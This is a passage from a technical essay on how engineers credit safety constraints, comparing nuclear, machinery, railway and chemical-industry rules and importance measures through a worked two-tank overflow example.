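| Supply tank of 20 cubic metres, kept full | 0.052 | 10 cubic metres |
| Receiver of 9 cubic metres | 0 | None |

The expected number of overflows at the plant as built is zero. Its design avoids about one overflow every 19 years compared with the first alternative, and about one every 190 years compared with the second. Overflows under the third alternative would be as frequent as under the first, but each spill would be ten times as large. Compared with the fourth, choosing a receiver of 10 cubic metres made no difference. The actual tanks and the arithmetic are the same in every comparison.

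The standard theory of counterfactuals would favour the alternative most like the actual plant, which could be a receiver of 9 or 11 cubic metres. Neither could overflow, so on that reading choosing 10 cubic metres prevented nothing, although choosing a receiver larger than the supply did prevent an overflow. An engineer should therefore credit the fact that the receiver holds more than the supply, not its exact size. This also makes it clearer which later changes would be harmless.

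It still leaves open what the plant would have built without that property. If the minutes of a design review show that the engineers nearly bought the 7-cubic-metre receiver with two alarms, the second row would be the fairest comparison. If nobody considered an alternative, the assessor has to choose one and give a reason, perhaps that it is common in the industry. The choice needs a reason because almost any plant would look good compared with a cheap and obviously dangerous design.

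For an existing plant, the useful comparison is often with a proposed change. If the manager wants a supply tank of 20 cubic metres, the third row shows what the plant would lose, whatever its original engineers had in mind.

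## How do engineering rules treat failures that are claimed to be impossible?

Nuclear power, machine building, railway signalling and the chemical industry each have rules for deciding whether an assessor should accept that a constraint holds, and whether the failure it rules out still needs an alarm, a calculation or a second barrier. Comparing the plant with other designs does not settle these questions, because it shows only how much the constraint is worth if it holds.

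### Removing the hazard

In 1974 a leak of hot cyclohexane exploded at a chemical works at Flixborough in England and killed 28 people. The plant held a lot of cyclohexane because only a small part reacted on each pass through the reactors and the rest had to be recirculated. Much of the discussion afterwards was about preventing leaks and limiting their effects. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, asked why the plant had to hold so much, and gave his answer in the title of a 1978 paper, *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak*.

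Kletz's principle is to remove a hazard where possible instead of guarding against it. A designer can use less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, or use it under milder conditions, for example diluted or at a lower temperature. These methods differ in how much of the hazard they remove. Replacing the flammable liquid in the two tanks with water would make a fire impossible, but halving the amount would only make a fire smaller.

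The argument for the principle is that removing a hazard also removes the need for safeguards against it, which people have to test and maintain and which a tired night shift can defeat. The main argument against relying on it too heavily is that removing one hazard can introduce another. Refrigerator makers replaced poisonous or flammable gases with chlorofluorocarbons, which were neither but later turned out to damage the ozone layer. A site that halves its stock of a chemical may need twice as many tanker deliveries, each with a hose that can leak. Anyone who credits a design with removing a hazard should therefore specify which hazard it removes.

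### What counts as inherent

By the late 1980s reactor designers were using "inherent" and "passive" in conflicting ways, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) brought experts together to agree on definitions, which it published in *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991). One of the experts' criteria was a "sanity test", which ruled out any definition under which someone could have called Three Mile Island or Chernobyl inherently safe before the accidents there.

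The experts adopted the strict sense of inherent safety, in which a basic choice of materials or design excludes the hazard. A power reactor's inherent hazards include radioactive fission products, the heat they continue to give off, a possible runaway rise in power, and the energy stored in high temperatures and pressures. An inherently safe reactor would have none of these hazards, which the IAEA considered impossible at any practical size, so it advised against calling a whole plant inherently safe. A plant can still be inherently safe against a single hazard. For example, a plant with no combustible materials is inherently safe against fire.

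On this definition, an inherent safety characteristic is "not subject to failure of any kind", and no change in the plant can make it unsafe. Any other safeguard could in principle fail, however reliable it is. Taken literally, this standard is very hard to meet. If a contractor leaves tins of paint in the plant and they burn, one can say either that the inherent safety failed or that a plant with paint in it no longer lacks combustible materials. The second answer keeps the definition intact, just as Lange's account keeps the constraint intact when somebody leaves liquid in the receiver. In both cases, the engineer still needs evidence that the plant matches its description.

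*Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), which Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) issued for consultation, gives a wider definition. A design is inherently safe if it eliminates hazards or if its arrangement ensures that the harm cannot happen. The two tanks would meet the second condition as long as the receiver starts empty. They would not meet the 1991 definition, because leftover liquid is a change that can make them unsafe.

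The wider definition gives designers credit for arrangements that rule out a harm, but it also makes the word easier to apply too broadly. The IAEA removed "inherently safe design" from the designers' descriptions in its 2009 report on small and medium-sized reactors, unless the phrase was part of a reactor's name. According to the report, the team behind IRIS, an American design, used "safety-by-design" for accidents that the design eliminates, makes less likely or makes less harmful. An assessor cannot tell from a label like that whether to enter zero or a small number.

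### Four grades of passive system

The 1991 experts divided passive safeguards, which rely on natural laws, the properties of materials or stored energy, into four categories.

| Category | Moving fluid? | Moving parts? | Signal from outside? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No | The metal cladding that encloses nuclear fuel |
| B | Yes | No | No | Air that circulates naturally around a containment building and cools it |
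| C | Possibly | Yes | No | A spring-loaded relief valve |
| D | Possibly | Possibly | Yes, to start | Cooling water that flows by gravity once battery-powered valves open |

The wall of the receiver belongs in category A. An overflow pipe belongs in category B, because liquid moves through it but it has no moving parts. Category D uses the term "passive" most loosely. It allows a sensor to start the process, provided that the energy comes from a store such as a battery or a raised tank, each valve acts only once, and nobody has to start the process by hand. The alarm that cuts the current to a spring-closed valve would nearly qualify for category D, although it is plainly an active measure.

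The IAEA calls a device fail-safe with respect to a stated failure if that failure leads directly to a safe condition. The same valve is fail-safe only against a power cut, which closes it, because a bent stem could hold it open.

ONR prefers passive measures to automatic ones, automatic measures to equipment that someone must switch on, and all of these to procedures, because a measure that depends on fewer outside things has fewer ways to fail. The 1991 experts warned, however, that engineers should not assume a device performs better because it is called "passive", but should evaluate it. A passive device can deform slowly over the years, be hard to test, or be sabotaged.

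Engineers can nevertheless test some features that depend directly on the laws of nature. In a contribution to the 2009 IAEA report, D. Wade of Argonne National Laboratory describes a method for fast reactors cooled by liquid metal. When such a reactor gets hotter, changes in its fuel and structure slow the chain reaction, so the power can adjust without anyone moving the control rods. Once the power has settled,

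0 = (P − 1)A + (P/F − 1)B + CT + R

P is the power and F the flow of coolant, both as fractions of their normal values. T is the change in the temperature of the incoming coolant, and R is the effect of moving the control rods. A, B and C measure how strongly the chain reaction responds to temperature in different parts of the reactor. All three change as the fuel burns and the structure ages, so operators need to remeasure them from time to time by moving the control rods, changing the flow and changing the incoming temperature, one at a time, and seeing where the power settles.

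If A is −10 and B is −30 in some suitable unit, and the flow falls by half while T and R stay at 0, then P is 40/70, so the power settles at 57% of normal. If it settled at 70% instead, the operators would know that the balance between A and B had changed. Wade reports that measurements at EBR-II, an American experimental reactor, showed that the method works. The method avoids the difficulty with the spare room because operators can use small, safe changes to measure how strong the protection is without removing it.

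### Two routes to practical elimination

Nuclear regulators are strictest about two kinds of accident. In one, the release of radioactive material is so large that protective measures limited in time and area would not be enough for people outside the site. In the other, the release comes before anyone can put protective measures into effect. ONR expects operators to show that they have "practically eliminated" the sequences of events that could lead to either. They can do this by showing that a sequence is physically impossible, or by showing with a high degree of confidence that safety measures make it extremely unlikely.

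To show that an accident is physically impossible, the engineer has to show that the plant lacks something the accident needs. For example, sodium cannot burn in a reactor that contains no sodium. An estimate of the accident's frequency would add little to this argument. The assessor needs to know whether the missing ingredient will stay missing and whether the engineer has considered every way the accident could happen, since one overlooked mechanism is enough to defeat the claim.

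For extreme unlikelihood, ONR asks for very low calculated frequencies and also for suitable safety measures at the first four levels of defence in depth. Defence in depth is a series of barriers, as independent of one another as possible, that starts with preventing faults and ends, at the fifth level, with the emergency response. Nobody can observe an accident that happens once in ten million years, so the analyst has to calculate its frequency from parts. Suppose that a fault occurs once in 1,000 years and that each of two safeguards fails one time in 100:

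0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001 a year

This calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If 5% of each safeguard's failures also disable the other, both fail about 6 times in 10,000 instead of once, which makes the accident about six times as likely. ONR likewise treats common causes, not the number of duplicate systems, as the limit on reliability.

A high degree of confidence is a separate requirement from a low frequency. Suppose an analysis calculates a frequency of one in 10 million years, but there is a 1% chance that it is badly wrong and the true frequency is one in 10,000 years. The expected frequency is then about 11 times the calculated one, almost entirely because of that 1%.

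The same kind of doubt affects claims of physical impossibility, but ONR does not ask for a probabilistic analysis of those. This exemption is defensible, because any figure for the chance of finding sodium in a plant that has never bought any would be invented. But it also gives designers a reason to present an unlikely event as impossible. They could do this by mistake, as Railton did with the star that supposedly had no denser state to enter. Assessors should therefore examine the claim of impossibility before accepting the lighter evidence requirement.

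### Components with nothing behind them

A reactor pressure vessel, the steel vessel that holds the core and its cooling water, doesn't fit either route well. If it burst, engineers could not count on any cooling system to keep the core covered. But steel vessels can burst, so the failure is not physically impossible.

In Britain, an operator may discount such a failure, which means leaving it out of the design basis, the set of faults that the plant must be able to withstand. ONR lets operators leave out many faults estimated to occur less than about once in 100,000 years. The vessel falls under a separate exception for failures that the operator rules out by specific arguments. Reactor components of this kind have seriously failed so rarely that engineers often cannot calculate a plausible frequency.

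Evidence about the quality of the component therefore takes the place of protection against its failure. For metal components, the 2026 consultation text asks for evidence on four points:

- The component is as free of defects as possible.
- It can tolerate defects.
- The operator thoroughly understands the relevant science and engineering.
- The component is strong enough for the most demanding situations in the safety case.

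The first two points work together, since a manufacturer tries to avoid every flaw and the engineer then assumes some remain. The edition that inspectors were using in 2025 spread these requirements over three principles, which the draft combines into one.

ONR's *Step 2 Assessment of Structural Integrity* (2025) describes how GE Vernova Hitachi plans to build such a case for the BWRX-300, a small boiling-water reactor. The case starts from compliance with the ordinary design code and follows a British model with several further "legs". These cover design and operating experience, materials and manufacture, testing at the start of the component's life, analysis of how it will age, and regular inspection.

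A calculation about cracks combines the legs. Suppose a crack 40 millimetres deep could break the vessel in the worst accident, and a crack might grow by 10 millimetres over the reactor's life. A new vessel must then have no crack deeper than 30 millimetres. The engineers might halve that figure for safety and require inspectors to prove on test pieces that they can reliably find a 15-millimetre crack. ONR wants a future safety case to show a suitable margin between the crack size that could break the vessel at the end of its life and the size that inspectors have shown they can find.

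This approach avoids an invented failure rate and uses several arguments, so a mistake in one need not invalidate the whole case. But the arguments are not fully independent. If the steel is more brittle than its makers believe, a smaller crack can break it, so the calculation is wrong and inspectors are looking for cracks of the wrong size. Unexpected properties in the steel caused trouble for the makers of the Flamanville reactor in France. Another objection is that the rule applies where a mistake would do the most damage, because a component qualifies when its failure would be intolerable. ONR calls the approach demanding and wants operators to avoid relying on it where possible.

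The evidence is supposed to support a judgment that the vessel is extremely unlikely to fail, not that it cannot fail. The design basis treats that small chance as zero, but ONR expects the separate probabilistic analysis to consider failures of passive components.

The BWRX-300 also shows how removing one failure can make another matter more. All the openings in its pressure vessel are above the fuel, so a broken pipe should not uncover the fuel. Kletz would have approved, since the design removes lower openings that could leak. But this protection depends on the vessel staying whole, so the case that its steel will not fail becomes more important.

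### Break exclusion in the BWRX-300

Designers use a related form of credit for pipes. A break exclusion zone is a stretch of piping built and supported so robustly that designers do not analyse what would happen if it broke. When a high-pressure pipe breaks, it can whip about, damage nearby equipment with a jet of water or steam, and flood several rooms.

GE Hitachi's *BWRX-300 UK Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Chapter 15.7* (2025) concedes that using these zones to screen out hazards does not meet British expectations. It accepts that a zone is justified only when the designers have done everything reasonably practicable to improve the case for the pipe. The supporting evidence must also be at least as good as in earlier British assessments.

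The order of these steps matters because if designers begin by excluding the break, nobody works out what it would damage or whether moving a cable or adding a wall would have made the exclusion unnecessary. However, restraints and shields around a pipe can get in the way of inspectors, so leaving them out may make the pipe less likely to fail.

GE Hitachi's analysis treats a system as high-energy if its fluid is hotter than 95 °C or at a pressure above 1,900 kilopascals. The company had also used a "2% rule", which counted a system as moderate-energy if it met these conditions for less than 2% of its operating time. The analysis therefore left out the most violent breaks in those systems. The company agreed not to use this rule in Britain, where regulators do not accept a short operating time as a reason to exclude the worst failures. The rule had covered seven systems, including one that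 cools the containment and reaches high-energy conditions only in an accident, when the plant most needs it.

Another gap was the company's assumption that moderate-energy pipes with supports designed for earthquakes could crack but not break completely, which reduces the calculated flood. Yet under the company's flooding method, analysts must assume that floor drains are blocked unless the design, tests and inspections show that they would stay clear. Applying the same rule to the pipes would have meant assuming a complete break until someone had shown otherwise.

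In December 2025 ONR reported that it had found no fundamental shortfall in the structural side of the design that could prevent construction in Britain. ONR did not endorse break exclusion, because the company had yet to develop its method for the zones. The company had also not begun to classify individual components. It had supplied claims and arguments for its structural case but no evidence, which is acceptable at that stage. The company does not plan another general assessment, so the question of break exclusion will probably return when someone proposes a site.

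### Faults that a machine builder may exclude

Machine builders deal with smaller accidents and have more freedom. ISO 13849, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades these parts from performance level a to e. At level e, dangerous failures must occur less than once in ten million hours on average. The designer must consider how components could fail but may leave out particular faults. The standard calls this fault exclusion and describes it as a compromise between safety requirements and the theoretical possibility of a fault.

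Under the standard, a designer may exclude a fault if it is technically improbable, if general engineering experience supports the exclusion, or if the technical requirements of the application and its hazard justify it. The designer must record a detailed justification. The second part of the standard lists common faults and the conditions for excluding them. For example, a designer may exclude a short circuit between two conductors if they run in separate cables, which an inspector can check by looking.

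Fault exclusion can also hide a weakness. Suppose a switch stops a press when someone opens the guard door. The switch contains two sets of contacts, so it appears to have two independent channels, but a single metal tongue on the door operates both. If the tongue snaps off inside the switch, both sets of contacts indicate the door is closed. A designer who excludes this breakage can still count two channels. At performance level e, the standard does not accept that exclusion for a door switch, so the designer needs a second switch.

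Without fault exclusion, no designer could finish an analysis, because every component can fail in some far-fetched way. But the person who decides to exclude a fault usually works for the company that saves money by excluding it, which weakens the rule. In Europe, manufacturers can certify most machines without an outside body. An exclusion may also depend on conditions that the buyer controls, such as how firmly the tongue is screwed to the door.

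### Failures that a railway may call incredible

EN 50129, the European standard for electronic railway signalling, sets a stricter test. For the most safety-critical functions, no credible single random hardware fault may create a danger. Designers can meet this test in three ways. In composite fail-safety, at least two items must agree before the system permits something risky, such as showing a green signal. In reactive fail-safety, one item does the work and a second detects dangerous faults in the first quickly enough to force a safe state. In inherent fail-safety, a single item is enough because none of its credible failures is dangerous.

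The traditional example is a signalling relay, a switch in which current through a coil lifts a metal arm and closes the contacts for a green light. If the current stops, the arm falls under its own weight and the contacts open. The relay would fail dangerously if the contacts welded together and stayed closed. Makers can prevent this by pairing a metal contact with a carbon one, since the two do not weld. The design also relies on gravity to open the contacts, so someone still has to show that the arm can't jam on its pivot.

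If a designer calls a dangerous failure incredible, the standard requires a justification based on the component's physical properties. It isn't enough that the failure is very unlikely in the designer's experience, though that could be a ground for excluding it in machinery. An independent assessor also examines the safety case, so the supplier's judgment is not final.

The strict test works well for simple components, where an engineer can list every way they might fail. A microprocessor has too many possible failures to list, so designers of computer-based signalling usually rely on two or more channels. The test also depends on having a safe state. A red signal is safe on most lines because a stopped train does little harm, but stopping a burning train in a tunnel could be disastrous. This agrees with the IAEA's view that "fail-safe" has meaning only for a stated failure and situation.

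### Multiplying layers or deleting the scenario

In the chemical industry, layer of protection analysis comes down to one multiplication:

f = f₀ × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here f₀ is the frequency of the event that starts the accident and each p is the probability that a layer fails on demand. With no spare room, the plant's 0.52 demands a year and an alarm with a p of 0.1 gave 0.052 overflows a year. Adding an overflow pipe with a p of 0.01 would reduce this to 0.00052 a year, or about one overflow every 1,900 years. The layers must be independent of one another and of the starting event. If the alarm and the pump share a controller whose failure makes the pump stick on, the analysis cannot credit the alarm against that failure.

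A constraint has no obvious place in this formula. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's book *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001) describes two practices. Some companies omit a scenario if an inherently safer design rules it out. For example, their analysts don't include bursting from overpressure if the vessel can withstand any pressure that could arise in it. Others treat the design as a protection layer that might fail. The book reports failure probabilities for such a layer from 0.1 down to one in a million, a range that shows how little data supports them, and uses 0.01 in its own examples.

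A third treatment is to estimate how often the constraint's conditions do not hold. British guidance for fuel storage does something similar when it treats spare room as an enabling condition. Suppose one transfer in 500 begins with more than 2 cubic metres in the receiver, so that a full transfer of 8 cubic metres would overflow it. The table compares the three treatments for the original two tanks.

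| Treatment of the spare room | Overflows a year with the alarm | Overflows a year without the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the scenario | 0 | 0 |
| Count the room as a layer that fails one time in 100 | 0.00052 | 0.0052 |
| Assume the room is missing in one transfer in 500 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

Deletion makes the alarm look worthless. Under the other two treatments, the alarm still makes an overflow ten times less likely, so the manager has a reason to keep testing it.

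The case for deletion is strongest when the constraint is permanent. If the plant replaced its flammable liquid with water, a figure of 0.01 for a fire in the tanks would be absurd. It would also discourage good design, because a company would get the same credit for removing a hazard as for adding a moderately reliable safeguard. Deletion also saves analysts from studying accidents that cannot happen.

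The argument against deleting a scenario that the design rules out is that later reviewers will have no record of it. Suppose a pump's casing can withstand the highest pressure the pump can produce, so the analyst deletes the scenario in which the casing bursts. Years later, a fitter installs a larger impeller, the rotating part that drives the liquid, and the pump can now produce more pressure than the casing can withstand. Whoever approves the change will check it against the recorded scenarios and find nothing about the casing.

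The third treatment is probably best for the two tanks, because its figure describes something staff can count by recording the level in the receiver before each transfer. At one transfer a week, though, 500 transfers take almost ten years, so the estimate will be rough for a long time. The method would not help with a pressure vessel, because nobody can count cases of undetected brittleness in its steel.

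A company that deletes a scenario can still keep a record of the conditions that rule it out. In *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), ONR expects a nuclear safety case to identify the operating limits, maintenance and inspections on which safety depends, and tells inspectors to check that the operator can trace these requirements through to the plant. For the two tanks, the size of the supply tank and the single pipe into the receiver need attention only when somebody changes the equipment. But somebody has to check every week that the receiver is empty, and that check can fail like any other procedure.

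## How much of the safety can be assigned to each measure?

The managers of a plant that pays for both alarm tests and weekly checks of the receiver may want to know how much of the plant's safety comes from each. Suppose the plant now makes 100 transfers a year, and the pump sticks in two of them. The alarm meets the formal standard for higher reliability and fails once in 100 demands. The receiver always has room for everything the pump could deliver.

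The plant would have 2 overflows a year with neither measure, and it has none with both. The alarm and the room therefore prevent 2 overflows a year together, but there is no obvious way to divide that total between them.

### The order of counting

An analyst who counts the alarm first will credit it with stopping 99 in every 100 overflows and the room with stopping the rest. Counting the room first gives the room credit for stopping all of them.

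| Order | Overflows a year the alarm saves | Overflows a year the room saves |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm first | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| Room first | 0 | 2 |
| Average of both orders | 0.99 | 1.01 |

Epidemiologists have the same problem when several risk factors contribute to one disease. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* describes "sequential" fractions, which give the extra share of disease that removing one risk factor would prevent after certain others have already been removed. These fractions are useful when health authorities plan to introduce measures one at a time, because the plan then sets the order in which the risk factors are removed.

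A decision at the plant usually determines the order of counting too, because the measure in question is counted last. A manager who wants to drop the alarm needs to know what it adds to a plant that already has the room. It adds nothing. An engineer who wants a larger supply tank needs to know what the room adds to a plant that already has the alarm. It prevents a further 0.02 overflows a year, or one every 50 years. The two contributions add up to only 0.02 because either measure alone would have stopped the other 1.98 overflows a year.

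The average in the last row is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing what a group achieves among its members. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) uses it to divide the error in a forecast of loan losses among three component models, which have no natural order. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) lists four conditions that no other method of division satisfies:

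- The shares add up to the total.
- Two members that would add the same amount to every possible group get equal shares.
- A member that would add nothing to any group gets nothing.
- If two totals are added together, such as the savings at two plants, each member's shares add up as well.

These give the alarm almost half the credit in a plant where removing it would make no difference. The alarm gets this share because it would be valuable in a plant without the room, and the average gives that imaginary plant as much weight as the real one.

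The shares also depend on how many measures are on the list. If the plant installs a second, independent alarm of the same kind, the room's share falls from 1.01 to 0.67 and the two alarms together get 1.33. This happens even though the room works as well as before and the second alarm has not prevented any overflows.

Reliability engineers have a measure that sometimes justifies the average. In 1975 Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan proposed ranking each component by the probability that its failure is the one that brings the system down. *Computing system signatures through reliability functions* (2012) notes that this probability equals the Shapley value when the components' lifetimes are independent and follow the same distribution. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip (1981) explain in *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other* that the two are equal because interchangeable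 components are equally likely to fail in any order if nobody repairs them.

An alarm may wear out in a few years, while a tank keeps its size for decades, so the alarm would nearly always fail first. The loss of the spare room in the tank would then finally leave the plant unprotected, and Barlow and Proschan's measure would give that room nearly all the importance. An analyst who gives both orders of failure equal weight needs a reason other than their likelihood.

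### Four measures of importance

Nuclear analysts avoid the choice of order by starting with the complete plant and changing one component at a time. Let R be the total risk and X the probability that the component fails. In the notation of Laitonen and Niemelä, in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*,

R = aX + b

The term aX covers every combination of failures that includes this component, and b covers all the others. The risk is R(1) = a + b if the component has certainly failed, and R(0) = b if it can never fail. The standard measures compare these quantities.

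| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | R(1) − R(0) = a | How strongly the risk depends on whether the component fails |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | aX / R | The share of the risk that involves the component's failure |
| Risk achievement worth | R(1) / R | How many times greater the risk would be if the component had failed |
| Risk reduction worth | R / R(0) | How many times smaller the risk would be if the component were perfect |

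*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) defined risk reduction worth to help a plant choose what to improve, and risk achievement worth to help it choose what to maintain. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) glossary, analysts can express both as differences instead of ratios.

For the tanks, let f be the probability that the alarm fails on demand and n the probability that the receiver has too little room. The expected number of overflows a year is

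R = 2 × f × n

With f at 0.01 and n at 0, R is 0. The alarm's Birnbaum importance is 2n, which is 0, and the room's is 2f, which is 0.02. The other three measures are undefined for both, because each requires dividing by zero.

A real risk model includes other accidents, so its total is not zero. Suppose a leaking hose also causes a spill once in 1,000 years, and the analyst counts all spills together.

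| Measure | Alarm | Room that is always there |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | 0 | 0.02 |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | 0 | 0 |
| Risk achievement worth | 1 | 21 |
| Risk reduction worth | 1 | 1 |

The room has the same Fussell-Vesely importance and risk reduction worth as a part that does nothing, because a perfect component contributes no risk and cannot be improved. Birnbaum importance and risk achievement worth do measure how much the plant's risk would rise without the room.

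They can do so only if the model includes the room, and there are good computational reasons to leave it out. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip exclude any component whose failure probability is 0 or 1, calling it "irrelevant to the system" because it cannot change state. Analysts also discard combinations of failures below a cut-off frequency to keep the calculation manageable, including any with a frequency of zero. Discarding a zero-frequency combination doesn't affect the total risk, but it removes the alarm from the model along with the room, so nobody calculates the 21.

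Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, suggest starting with rough estimates and then collecting good data mainly on the events with the highest Birnbaum importance. In this plant, an analyst who had kept the room in the model would therefore put all the effort into finding out whether the receiver is empty, which seems right. Haugen and Rausand see a possible weakness in Birnbaum importance because it ignores the component's own failure probability. For a constraint this is an advantage, because Birnbaum importance still works when that probability is zero.

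### One transfer in a thousand

Now suppose one transfer in 1,000 starts with 3 cubic metres left in the receiver. Ignoring the hose, R is 2 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00002 overflows a year, or one every 50,000 years.

| Measure | Alarm | Room |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | 1 | 1 |
| Risk achievement worth | 100 | 1,000 |
| Risk reduction worth | Undefined | Undefined |

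Fussell-Vesely importance is 1 for both measures because every overflow now requires both to fail. Risk reduction worth is still undefined because making either one perfect would reduce the risk to zero.

The alarm is valuable again because it is the only protection in the few transfers that begin with leftover liquid. Its failure probability no longer multiplies zero, so the alarm makes overflows 100 times rarer for any n above zero.

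The ratio of 100 can mislead, though, because it would be the same if leftover liquid occurred in one transfer in a billion. When an accident requires every safeguard to fail, a safeguard's risk achievement worth is simply 1 divided by its own failure probability. Laitonen and Niemelä give a more general relation:

risk achievement worth ≈ 1 + Fussell-Vesely importance × (1/X − 1)

Anyone who knows the failure probability can therefore work out either measure from the other. The room's score of 1,000 comes mostly from the analyst's choice of 0.001 for n. If the analyst had chosen 0.002, or one transfer in 500, the score would be 500.

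An absolute figure is more useful to the manager. Without the alarm there would be 0.002 overflows a year, and with it there are 0.00002, so the alarm prevents 0.00198 a year, or about one every 500 years. If an overflow would cost £10 million, the alarm is worth about £20,000 a year, which the manager can compare with the cost of testing it. This figure falls smoothly to zero as the chance of leftover liquid does. The alarm's Shapley share barely depends on that chance, rising only from 0.990 when leftover liquid is impossible to 0.991 here.

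The calculation assumes that the receiver check and the alarm fail independently. But crews that forget to check the receiver may also tend to forget to test the alarm. If the alarm therefore fails in one in ten of the transfers that start with leftover liquid, overflows are ten times as frequent as calculated.

The 1 in 1,000 here is how often staff leave liquid behind. If it were instead the engineer's probability that the tanks don't match their drawings, the other 99.9% would be a probability of perfection, meaning a degree of belief that the measure will never fail. The plant would then have either no overflows or 0.02 a year for its whole life, and the average of 0.00002 a year would describe neither case.

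### Pipes, tanks and walls in the rankings

American nuclear operators use importance measures to decide which components need special testing and quality control. The *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), from the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, treats a component as potentially safety-significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.005 or its risk achievement worth is above 2. With one bad transfer in 1,000, both the alarm and the room easily qualify. In the version with a perfect room and a leaking hose, only the room qualifies.

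NEI concedes that risk models are generally less good at assessing passive components such as pipes and tanks, and has separate rules for several cases in which a passive feature would otherwise be missed. Analysts may leave a component out of the earthquake model because it is very robust, but the plant must then preserve that robustness, whatever category the component is assigned. Fire barriers are generally outside the scheme unless the analyst can quantify the effects of their failure. A wall that protects against objects thrown by tornadoes may rank low in a detailed model if tornadoes are rare at the site, but a simpler screening method counts the wall as significant however rare tornadoes are.

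The most useful rule for constraints is the one for plants that only screen their fire risks. Reviewers go back through the fire scenarios that analysts screened out, and they count a function as safety-significant if a scenario would have stayed in without it. A chemical plant that applied this rule to its deleted overflow scenario would identify the spare room as safety-significant and have a reason to protect it.

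Ranking parts by ratio can also make an unchanged passive part seem more important. Laitonen and Niemelä give the example of a water line with one pump, one valve and a pipe that fails with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Adding a second pump and valve lowers the system's failure probability from about 0.01 to 0.00002. The pipe is the same, but its Fussell-Vesely importance rises from 0.001 to 0.47 and its risk achievement worth from 99 to about 47,000. Its Birnbaum importance stays at 1, because the system still fails whenever the pipe does. Laitonen and Niemelä therefore recommend using Birnbaum importance together with the failure probability.

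The opposite mistake is to rank a part low because it rarely fails, even though its failure would be disastrous. When NRC staff reviewed a proposed set of ranking criteria, they found that some areas of plants would rank low even though flooding there would lead to core damage more than one time in 1,000. According to a *Method Comparison Table* of two ranking methods for passive components, plants that use the established method rate "Class 1" components as highly significant regardless of their ranking. The proposed method does the same for the Class 1 parts of the boundary that holds in the reactor's cooling water. This exception is sensible, but it means the ranking doesn't affect how those components are rated.

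The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had expected such problems. Its *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) calls the definition of importance "somewhat arbitrary" and points out that a group of components can matter even if no single member does. It also says that nobody knew how the thresholds related to accident frequency. The committee preferred to calculate directly how each decision would change that frequency. The manager's figure of 0.00198 comes from this kind of calculation.

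All of these methods need a failure probability, and passive parts fail too rarely for us to estimate one from their failures. Uryasev, Samanta and Vesely, in *Issues and approaches in risk-based aging analyses of passive components*, discuss adding the part to the model, raising the failure probability of an active component that stands in for it, or multiplying the part's failure probability by the importance of the whole system. A stand-in works for a pipe that feeds a pump, because the flow stops if either fails. But it would not work for the spare room, which protects the plant after the alarm has failed.

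Uryasev and colleagues rank ageing parts by the change in each part's failure probability multiplied by the part's importance. This method also works for constraints, because the starting probability can be zero. If a new work schedule raises the chance of leftover liquid from 0 to 0.001, multiplying that change by the room's Birnbaum importance of 0.02 gives an increase of 0.00002 overflows a year.

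A passive system can also fail when none of its parts has broken. In *EPRI Guidance for Passive System Reliability Analysis*, Thornsbury, Howard and colleagues (2026) explain that natural circulation, for example, may cool a reactor too little under some combinations of temperature and flow. One method maps a "failure surface" that separates the conditions in which the system works from those in which it doesn't, then estimates how often real conditions will cross it. For the two tanks, that surface is the line where their combined liquid reaches 10 cubic metres. The plant normally has 8 cubic metres, so its margin is 2.

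Thornsbury and colleagues report that the treatment of uncertainty can change such estimates by orders of magnitude, and that regulators pay more attention to the margin than to the exact probability. The margin is also easier for plant staff to check.

### Was the alarm needed last Tuesday?

An importance measure describes a plant over many transfers, but someone may also ask whether the alarm was needed in one transfer that ended safely. Judea Pearl's probability of necessity is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a certain factor, given that both did occur. Let y be a transfer without an overflow, x a working alarm and x′ an alarm that is out of order. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that under two assumptions

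probability of necessity = [P(y | x) − P(y | x′)] / P(y | x)

In the plant without the spare room, every transfer with a working alarm is safe, and so are 98% of those without one, because the pump stops by itself. The alarm was therefore needed in about 2% of safe transfers, since (1 − 0.98)/1 = 0.02. With the spare room, every transfer is safe with or without a working alarm, so the alarm was needed in none. If one transfer in 1,000 starts with 3 cubic metres in the receiver, the alarm was needed in one safe transfer in 50,000.

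How much of the safety can be assigned to a measure depends on the period considered. Without the room or the alarm, the chance of completing 100 transfers safely is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. If the alarm worked all year and there was no overflow, there is about an 87% chance that the plant needed it at some point. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held an exposure responsible for an illness if it more than doubled the risk. By a similar standard, the alarm would get credit for the safe year but not for any single safe transfer.

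The first assumption is exogeneity, which here means that whether the alarm works has nothing to do with how the transfer would otherwise go. Suppose instead that the alarm fails only during power cuts, which also stop the pump. The plant's records would show no overflows with the alarm working and none with it out of order, and the formula would give zero. Tian and Pearl correct for this by adding

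[P(y | x′) − P(y if someone disabled the alarm every time)] / P(x and y)

If power cuts affect 1% of transfers and the pump sticks in 2% of the rest, the correction is (1 − 0.9802)/0.99, which brings the answer back to 0.02. But the plant can't get 0.9802 from its ordinary records. It would have to disable the alarm or know how often the pump sticks.

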